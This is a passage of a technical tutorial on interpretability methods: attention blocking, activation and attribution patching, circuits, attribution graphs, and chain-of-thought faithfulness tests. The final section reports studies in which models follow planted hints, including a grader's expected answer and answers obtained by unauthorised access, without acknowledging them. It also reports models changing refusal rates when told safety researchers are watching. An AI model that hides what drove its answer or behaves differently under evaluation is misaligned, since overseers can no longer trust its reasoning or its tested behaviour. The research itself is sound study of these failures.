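The usual control is to block other connections in the same layers. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, did this with Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between options instead of generating text. Each option has a short name and a one-sentence description, and the model calculates a score at a marker token in front of each option. The researchers moved every name to another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name and the wrong description. They then blocked attention from each marker to different parts of the input in layers 14 to 17 of 28. The table shows the results for a version they had fine-tuned, on question types they hadn't used to choose the layers. The last column covers all question types.

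| What the markers couldn't attend to | Followed the name after the swap | Correct with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| No block | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Their own option's name | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Their own option's description | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| The text that the question is about | 76.2% | 90.3% |
| The other options | 71.9% | 90.3% |
| The question | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Only the name and the description made much difference, and they had opposite effects. The controls are strong because they blocked far more of the input. The text made up 38.5% of the tokens, while a marker's own name and description together made up 2.5%.

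The last column shows the redundancy problem again. With the original names, the name and the description both point to the right option, so blocking either one hardly affects accuracy. The markers' use of the name shows up only after the swap, when the name and the description point to different options.

Khan and colleagues wrongly predicted that the markers would read the names in the first third of the network. Attention weights would have been only a partial guide. Across windows of four layers, the average weight on the name had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking the name. The correlation between an individual head's weight on the name and the effect of disabling that head was 0.01 across the 448 heads.

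Testers also need controls when they claim that particular attention heads matter. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) studied questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese person or a Caucasian American to speak about Feng Shui, or whether either would do. They measured how much further a model moved away from "either" when the prompt included the identity associated with the topic rather than an unrelated one. In each of eight models, they blocked attention from the associated identity to the topic in two or three chosen heads, which reduced this shift by 9% to 23%.

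Damage to those heads might explain the drop, so the researchers also blocked attention from the other identity to the topic in the same heads. This increased the effect by 5% to 6% in the four instruction-tuned models. Blocking the associated identity in any heads might also have reduced the effect, so they repeated the original block in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, 100 times for each instruction-tuned model. None of the 400 random choices reduced the effect as much as the original choice, and the average change was within 0.2% of zero.

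Floro and Benedetto also scaled the contribution they had blocked up and down. In four of the eight models, the effect grew steadily with the contribution, and doubling or tripling the contribution made the effect 5% to 11% larger than normal. In both Llama models, tripling it made the effect drop substantially. There is good evidence that the chosen heads contribute to the effect, but more than three-quarters of the effect remained when their contribution was blocked, so most of it must arise in some other way.

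Both studies average over many prompts. For the launch notes, a tester could block attention in the same layers to an equally long sentence about parking, and block attention in random sets of heads to the launch sentence.

### Copying an activation from one prompt to another

Activation patching replaces a signal instead of blocking it. The tester needs two prompts that differ only in the fact, such as launch notes that say "Friday" and the same notes with "Monday". The two words should have the same number of tokens so that all positions line up. The procedure, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), is:

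1. Run the Friday prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the Monday prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one. This might be the output of one head, or the vector at one position after one layer.
3. Let the later layers continue from there, and measure how the answer changes.
4. Repeat for every activation of interest.

A convenient measure is the log ratio ln(p(Friday) / p(Monday)). If the model assigns "Friday" a probability of 0.90 and "Monday" 0.01 on the Friday prompt, the log ratio is ln 90 = 4.50. If those probabilities are reversed on the Monday prompt, it is −4.50. If copying one activation from the Friday run into the Monday run raises the log ratio to 0, it has restored half of the difference.

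Since the prompts differ only in the day, any activation that restores the answer "Friday" must contain information from that word. At the start of the network, copying the vector for "Friday" is the same as editing the prompt. In later layers, copying activations shows where the information has gone. Khan and colleagues used this method on their option-choosing model, copying activations from a run with the original names into a run with swapped names. The table shows how much of the right option's lead each copy restored, on the question types they used to choose components.

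| Copied after layer | Vectors at the names | Vectors at the markers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 17 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Correcting the names repairs most of the damage up to layer 15 but does little by layer 20, because information from the names has already reached the markers. This also explains why blocking the markers' attention to the names had much less effect in windows that started after layer 19. A tester who is unsure whether information got past a block can use patching to find out when it moved.

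### What each direction shows

Copying from the Friday run into the Monday run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore "Friday". Copying from the Monday run into the Friday run tests whether the original activation was necessary to keep "Friday" as the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give very different results. Suppose two heads, A and B, carry the day to the end of the prompt:

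| How the heads combine | One Friday activation copied into the Monday run | One Monday activation copied into the Friday run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Restores "Friday" | Changes nothing |
| Both heads are needed | Changes nothing | Breaks the answer |

The same problem arises when two sentences in the input both give the launch day, but here the redundancy is inside the network. Patching in both directions is often worthwhile, because either direction alone can miss a head that matters.

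The choice of prompts determines which parts of a model a patch can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that process the landmark, while copying them from the Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that represent the language. Neither patch finds parts that work the same way in the original prompt and the prompt it copies from.

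Patching between the Friday and Monday versions of the launch notes finds the parts of the model that carry information about the day, but doesn't show whether the model links the launch to its day or just copies the most recent weekday. A better test of that uses the prompts "The launch is on Friday. The review is on Tuesday" and "The review is on Friday. The launch is on Tuesday". The weekdays appear in the same order in both, so a model that copies the latest weekday would give Tuesday as the launch day both times. If the answer changes, patching between the two prompts can find the parts that track which event goes with which day.

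### How a patch can mislead

A patch can understate a head's importance because other heads compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a head adds 2 to the log ratio and its backups restore 1.4, the patch shows an effect of only 0.6.

How the answer is measured also matters. A component that adds 2 to a token's raw score can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer log ratios, but these can produce false positives. In the Monday run, a patch that simply disrupts the network might lower the probability of "Monday" from 0.90 to 0.01 and leave "Friday" at 0.01. The log ratio of "Friday" to "Monday" would rise from −4.50 to 0, which looks like half a restoration, although "Friday" is no more likely than before. Checking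 the two probabilities separately reveals the mistake.

Patching only part of an activation carries another risk. Some researchers copy a single direction of an activation, hoping to isolate one piece of information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such a patch can work through a direction that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Imagine an activation with two numbers:

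- The first is 1 for Friday and −1 for Monday, but later layers ignore it.
- The second affects the answer, but it is 0 for both days.

The Friday activation is (1, 0) and the Monday activation is (−1, 0). Copying the whole Friday activation into the Monday run changes nothing, because later layers ignore the only number that differs. If the tester copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the Monday activation becomes (0, 1), and the answer changes because the second number is now 1. The tester might wrongly conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to carry information about the day. In this case, checking the result by copying the whole activation would reveal the error.

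### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Exact patching takes one run per activation, so patching each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads separately at every position of a 500-token prompt would take 512,000 runs. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all of these effects from one ordinary run on each prompt and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here M is the measure of the answer, a is an activation in the run being patched, and a′ is the same activation in the other run. The gradient ∂M/∂a is computed in the run that contains a. The formula resembles input × gradient, but it applies to activations inside the network and uses the change from a to its value on a second prompt instead of to zero.

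Attribution patching is also a straight-line estimate, so it fails badly when an effect has levelled off. Suppose the output is the sigmoid function

σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

and the patch moves a from 6 to 0. The output falls from 0.9975 to 0.5, a drop of 0.4975. But the curve is almost flat at 6, where its slope is only 0.00247, so the formula predicts a drop of 6 × 0.00247 = 0.0148. The estimate is about 34 times too small. In the opposite direction, from 0 to 6, the slope at the start is 0.25 and the formula predicts a rise of 1.5, three times the true change and more than the function's whole range.

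A log ratio solves this problem because ln(σ(a) / (1 − σ(a))) equals a, so a linear estimate of it is exact. The log ratio doesn't help with nonlinear functions inside the network, such as the softmax in each attention head.

### Finding and correcting the bad estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than from curvature in the patched component's own response. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

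Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series:

corrected effect = δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ = a′ − a, and H is the table of second derivatives of M with respect to a. The software can calculate the second term with one extra backward pass, without building the whole table. The size of the second term divided by the size of the first gives a reliability score, and a high score is a warning that the original estimate may be wrong.

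In the sigmoid example, the second term adds 0.0442 to the predicted drop. The reliability score is 0.0442 / 0.0148 = 3.0, ten times the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend, so it correctly marks the original estimate as unreliable. The corrected estimate is still only 0.059, because both terms are calculated at 6, where the curve is nearly flat, and miss the steep part near 0. Splitting the move into five equal steps and recalculating both terms at the start of each step gives 0.488, close to the true 0.4975.

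Both versions were tested on several tasks. The name task uses prompts such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which contain the answer, in this case Mary. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
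|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The five-step correction worked well for names in two of the three models. For Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. For factual recall, even five steps left errors of 40% or more. This difference between tasks may be due partly to the type of edit, since the recall tests replaced a word with a random token, while the name tests swapped one name for another. On smaller models, integrated gradients along the same path was usually about as accurate for the same number of backward passes.

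One head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by true effect on the name task but twenty-seventh by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Because of this error, someone who examined only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have missed it. The head had a reliability score of 1.32, and the correction moved it up to twelfth.

However, the score produces many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Flagging still helps choose which activations to patch exactly, because a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary check.

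### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calculates this coefficient by treating some parts of the network as constants during the backward pass. For example, many models use the function x · σ(x) in their MLP blocks. RelP treats σ(x) as a fixed number, so the coefficient is σ(x) instead of the function's true slope.

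A patch that moves x from −2 to 0 shows why this might help. The function rises from −0.238 to 0, but its slope at −2 is −0.091, so the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.182, which has the wrong sign. RelP's coefficient is σ(−2) = 0.119, so its estimate is 2 × 0.119 = 0.238, the correct rise. The estimate is exact here because the patch ends at zero. For a patch from −2 to 2, RelP's estimate is 0.48, which has the right sign but is much smaller than the true rise of 2.0.

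Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the name task. They tested eight models and three kinds of activation in each. RelP had the higher correlation with exact patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, including these:

| Model and activation | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
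| GPT-2 Small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| Gemma2-2B, running total at each position | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B, MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2-7B, attention outputs | 0.395 | 0.569 |

RelP needs no more runs than attribution patching, so these large gains take almost no extra computation. The results are much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, and the comparison covers only one task with sentences built from three templates. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the estimates have the right size. Unlike an ordinary gradient, RelP requires suitable rules for each type of network.

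### An estimate that works in one model and fails in another

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied attribution patching to two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. They replaced words in the instruction with synonyms, more general terms or unrelated objects, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", or removed the instruction. They measured how far the model's output was from a recorded demonstration of the original task, and checked the estimates for some layers with exact patching.

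The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. The worst estimates were for edits that changed a direction in the instruction. In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching predicted that restoring the activation from the original instruction would leave the error almost unchanged or slightly increase it, but exact patching showed a clear reduction. Leaving out the direction edits raised the correlation only to 0.097, so the estimates of effect size were also poor for other edits.

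Someone who relied on the estimates alone would have concluded that these layers hardly used the direction in the instruction. Good agreement in one model is therefore no reason to trust the estimates in another. The two models differ in many ways, so the study can't show why the method failed in one of them.

### Using a few exact patches to correct the rest

Testers commonly check the largest estimates with exact patches, but this can't find a component whose effect the gradient has badly underestimated. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, spend part of the budget on a more representative sample. For a single prompt, their method works as follows:

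1. Estimate every effect with attribution patching and sort the components into groups by the size of the estimate.
2. Patch a few components from each group exactly, and record the error of each estimate.
3. Add the median of these errors to every estimate that remains unchecked.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

For example, if most of the sampled estimates are about 0.02 too low, the method adds 0.02 to all the others. This works because the errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the method reduced the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The gain is modest, but the method needs no data from other prompts, so it suits a local test.

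Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even the exact individual effect of every component wouldn't show what happens when several change at once. If either of two heads is enough to produce the model's answer, the tester has to replace both in the same run to see their effect.

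## Reconstructing the whole mechanism

The goal of a full mechanistic analysis is to identify every component and connection that carries a fact from the prompt to the response, and to confirm each one's role by intervening on it. This would show how the important heads produce an answer together, which a ranked list of those heads doesn't show.

### Finding a circuit

All later layers read the running total that a component adds to, so it can directly affect another component many layers further on. Models with only 3 to 4 billion parameters have 87,000 to 390,000 such connections, by the count in *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026). Circuit discovery tries to find the few that matter for a behaviour:

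1. Choose a prompt and a version of it that changes the answer, such as the launch notes with "Friday" and the same notes with "Monday".
2. Estimate how much patching each component or connection would change the answer.
3. Keep the ones with the largest effects.
4. Disable the resulting circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears, and disable everything else to see whether it survives.

Exact patching is usually too slow for step 2. A common substitute is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two runs.

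Researchers usually combine results from many prompts, so a published circuit tends to describe a task rather than one response. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how well such circuits describe their tasks. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, science questions and the name task on which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components they kept for at least half of the prompts. They repeated this with individual neurons (the units inside MLP blocks) and with RelP in place of EAP-IG.

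| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from disabling a task's own circuit instead of another task's (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts, but they weren't specific to the task. Disabling another task's circuit did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recurred across prompts.

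Inconsistency between prompts isn't a problem for a local test, because the neurons that produced one answer don't have to produce the next. Disagreement between methods on the same prompt is more serious. EAP-IG's and RelP's scores for the heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Both methods estimate the effects of patches, so at least one must often rank the components badly.

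The resulting circuits differed too. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

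### When the context contradicts memory

Researchers have studied in particular detail what happens inside a model when the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), each prompt contains a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question asking for the capital of Poland. The model can answer "London" from the context or "Warsaw" from memory.

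To find heads that favour one answer, the researchers calculated

direct contribution of a head = h · (u_Warsaw − u_London)

Here h is the vector that the head adds at the last position, and the two u vectors are the ones the model uses to score each word as the next token. A positive result means the head favours Warsaw, and a negative result means it favours London. Yu and colleagues call the first kind memory heads and the second kind in-context heads, or context heads in later work. The formula leaves out the head's effects through later layers, so they also tested heads by rescaling their contributions.

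The largest effect came from a single memory head in Pythia-1.4b, a model with 384 heads. Multiplying its contribution by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the context from 26% to 86.2%, and cut the share taken from memory from 43% to 4%. This shows that one head can control the answer, but not that it normally does, because with a negative factor the head's contribution counts against the answer it usually supports. Strengthening the same head raised the share of answers from memory only to 50%.

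The result also didn't carry over to other kinds of fact, such as which company developed a product. For those facts, the same rescaling made both the context's answer and the memorised one less common. Yu and colleagues examined the head's weights and found that it mainly promotes words related to geography, so "memory head" was too general a name for it.

### Heads that switch sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's role can change even when the facts stay the same. They gave a Gemma model false claims about capital cities, either as one sentence or as a paragraph of persuasive false evidence, and set the output of one head at a time to zero. The table shows the average change in the probability of the answer given in the context, for the four heads whose removal raised that probability most in the one-sentence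 version.

| Head (layer, number) | One false sentence | Persuasive paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the context was one false sentence, all four heads worked against the context's answer, so they were memory heads in Yu and colleagues' sense. (Li and colleagues call them context heads.) When the context was the paragraph, the last two heads supported the context's answer, and removing them made the memorised answer more likely. A head's output depends on what earlier layers pass to it, so the same weights can have opposite effects on different prompts.

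The effects weren't additive either, so testing components one at a time would not have predicted their combined effect. With the paragraph in the prompt, the model gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Li and colleagues ranked the interventions by how much each raised this probability on its own, then combined the top ones. The best one raised it to 0.12 and the best three together raised it to 0.24, but the best ten together raised it only to 0.14.

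*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeats Yu and colleagues' behavioural experiments on 31 models. It cites the switching heads as a reason to doubt that changing one head can reliably steer a model, and describes the change in the conflict as slight. Going from one sentence to a persuasive paragraph is a fairly large edit, but much smaller edits also changed the models' answers. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt used Yu and colleagues' question format. It gave the memorised capital 95% of the time when the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", with the country changed to match the question.

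Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. They didn't test individual heads under each wording, so the same heads may be involved in both cases but receive different inputs. Still, a circuit found with one question format may be a poor guide to how the model answers another.

Pandere and colleagues found more stability when they compared three base models with the versions trained to follow instructions. Eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same before and after this training, and only two or three heads per model family switched between favouring context and favouring memory. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because they varied only the type of conflict, while Pandere and colleagues varied only the model's training.

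Their interventions are also evidence that context heads exist, at least for conflicts with one false sentence. Suppressing the five strongest context heads in the base versions lowered the share of answers that followed the context by 0.83 in Gemma, 0.41 in Qwen and 0.31 in Llama. Suppressing five random heads from the later layers had almost no effect. But Llama had followed the context in 0.68 of cases before suppression, so about half of its use of the context must have come from something other than those five heads.

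Conflicts between two facts that a model has memorised may involve other mechanisms. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) looked for a circuit common to all such conflicts and didn't find one, but its method for choosing attention heads was coarse and it examined little of the MLP blocks.

Even if a head usually favours answers from the context, its activity is only weak evidence that the context produced a particular answer. For the launch notes prompt, the tester would have to disable the head and measure the change. To tell whether the head was using the launch sentence or the sign-off, the tester would also need to block its attention to each one separately.

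### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP blocks do many unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to say what one of them contributes to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, instead breaks the work of the MLP blocks into features. A feature is a unit that is active on only a small part of all text and often has a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "a word is about to be abbreviated". The result is an attribution graph, which describes how one prompt led to one output token. The method has six steps:

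1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of all the MLP blocks using features. Each feature reads the running total at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both inaccurate outputs and having many active features.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention weights.
3. Build a replacement model for this prompt, with features in place of the MLP blocks and the saved attention weights held fixed. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP output exactly, add an error term to make up the difference.
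4. Calculate how much each input token, feature and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. Prune the graph, keeping the parts with the most influence on the output.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check that the effects match the graph.

Fixing the attention weights in step 3 makes the contributions in step 4 simple to calculate. For a source s and a later feature t,

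edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

and the total input to t is the sum of its edges. Suppose a feature that promotes "Friday" receives 2.4 from a feature for the word "Friday" in the notes, 0.9 from a feature for questions about dates, and 0.7 from an error term. Its total input is 4.0, and 17.5% of that has no explanation.

The features alone reproduce the model only roughly. Without error terms or fixed attention, the largest replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. With the error terms and fixed attention, the replacement always matches the original on the prompt being studied. This match is no evidence that the mechanism is right, because the error terms are defined to produce it.

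Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group similar features by hand and name each group.

In one example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continues with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading through features for the word's first letter to features that promote "DAG". When the researchers reversed the features for one of these words in the original model, the features for its first letter weakened, as the graph predicted.

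Broader checks gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the replacement, the results were similar one layer later but diverged widely over many layers, so the graphs predict short steps better than long chains.

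### Fixed attention and unexplained errors

In the acronym example, the word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. Such a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it.

They report many cases in which this makes a graph "essentially useless". One prompt mentions Aunt Sally, then breaks off after a second "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the output. A head probably attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt" before, but the graph doesn't show this step.

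The launch notes have the same problem. A graph could show "Friday" in the notes leading directly to "Friday" in the answer whether the model links the launch to its day or just copies the most recent weekday. A deletion test would reveal almost as much. Later in 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) described a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and add them to the graphs. Some tools from 2026 still hold attention fixed.

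The error terms are the other large gap. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the best transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the best one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. An error term has no inputs in the graph, so researchers can't trace the computation back past it. When a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal back to the request.

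By default, the graphs also contain only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found features that represent being unable to answer, which other features switch off when the model recognises a name. If a model answers because those features were switched off, a default graph won't show that cause.

### Automating the interpretation

An expert needs about two hours to read the attribution graph of one short prompt, according to a figure cited in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026). The paper's graph of Gemma-2-2B on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" contained 1,182 features. Birardi and Paulo's software runs a few related prompts, records which words activate each feature, and uses fixed rules to group and name the features.

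It placed 458 of the features into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". These groups carried about 53% of the influence from the input to the output. In a graph of the same prompt that a person had annotated, 21 features in five groups carried 30%. In both graphs, about half of the influence or more flowed outside the groups.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, without holding attention fixed. In 72.8% of pairs, the model switched to the second state's capital, compared with 0.7% for random features. The success rate on three other subjects ranged from 18.9% for painters to 77.8% for authors. For each pair, they reported the best of seven combinations of groups and also searched for a strength that worked, so these rates show what the features can do under strong intervention, not how much they contribute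 in a normal run.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process, including the written descriptions. It uses the model's own neurons as features, so it doesn't need a transcoder. It profiles each neuron by estimating which input tokens activate it and which output tokens it promotes. It groups neurons with similar profiles, then has one language model describe each group and another try to predict the group's profile from the description.

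On a circuit for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, predictions from ADAG's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.774 with the input profiles, compared with 0.779 for predictions from an expert's descriptions. For output profiles, ADAG scored higher than the expert, with 0.812 compared with 0.648. These scores measure how well the descriptions fit the estimated profiles, not whether the estimates are right. ADAG's estimates also ignore how the model's attention patterns are computed.

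The interventions are better evidence. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group for the names of capital cities made the model answer "Texas" instead. These results fit a two-step process in which the model finds the state and then its capital. But Arora and colleagues chose this question because researchers already understood it well, so it is a weak test of whether ADAG can explain an unfamiliar answer.

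### Compared with deleting the sentence

A mechanistic analysis and a deletion test produce different things at very different costs.

| | Deletion test | Circuit | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | The change in the response's probability | Heads, MLP blocks or neurons, with their connections | Features and their connections for one output token |
| Access needed | Token probabilities | The whole network | The whole network, and usually a trained transcoder |
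| Work for one prompt | Two runs for one sentence | A few runs with gradients, then interventions | Runs with gradients, interventions and up to hours of reading |
| Main weakness | Misses redundant sentences and doesn't show the route | Depends on the method and the choice of units | Leaves out the causes of attention, and contains errors |

Training a transcoder alone takes a lot of compute, and the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Outside researchers can avoid training their own for some models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of popular open models, and Birardi and Paulo used a public transcoder for Gemma-2-2B.

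Current mechanistic analyses are approximations, so they can't simply serve as the ground truth for tests that use less compute. If a gradient score ranks the launch sentence low and a graph ranks it high, either could be wrong. Agreement can also mislead, because most circuits and graphs are built using gradients too and may contain the same errors. An exact deletion is better evidence of whether the answer depended on the sentence, since it measures that dependence in the original model.

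A tester can still use a graph to choose which deletions to try. If it shows strong paths from both the launch sentence and the sign-off, the tester should delete the two together, even if deleting either one alone changed nothing. A circuit can also help the tester choose new prompts. If the heads seem to copy the most recent weekday in the notes, the tester can add another weekday further down and run the model again.

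## Checking the model's stated reasons and reasoning steps

Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. A tester can check this passage for mentions of the launch sentence, such as "the notes say the launch has moved to Friday", without deleting anything or looking inside the network. A mention doesn't prove that the model used the sentence, because a model can give a reason that made no difference to its answer. It can also leave out what did influence the answer. Researchers call an account faithful if it describes what actually influenced the answer, and they check this by changing the prompt or the reasoning and measuring the effect.

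### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the usual test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a much larger version on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

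1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick one of the three wrong options at random and ask again, with a hint that points to it.
3. Count the hint as an influence only if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. In those cases, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The five text hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs (34%). Young used two methods for step 4. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer, and merely mentioning the hint was not enough. In the second, a keyword search accepted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor said", and a panel of three other models judged the cases without one.

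| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
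| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The model probably often mentioned the opinion in its reasoning and then argued for the answer on other grounds. A reader could tell that the model had noticed the hint, but not that the hint had changed the answer.

With Sonnet as the judge, the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the gap. These rates therefore can't be used as the probability that a given piece of reasoning is faithful.

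Step 3 is also a rough measure of influence. It compares single runs, so an answer might change by chance. It also misses a hint that made the wrong option more likely, but not enough for the model to choose it. Repeating each run would help with both problems.

The models mentioned hints far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A keyword search found mentions of them in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so many final answers may have contained few reasons of any kind. It is therefore worth reading the reasoning whenever it is available.

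Hints can also affect behaviour in open-ended tasks. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a forum post, describes prompts that announced a review by safety researchers. The announcement made Claude Opus 4.7 about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, but Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely. Neither model's reasoning mentioned the evaluation on the prompts used for this comparison.

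### Asking for the reason afterwards

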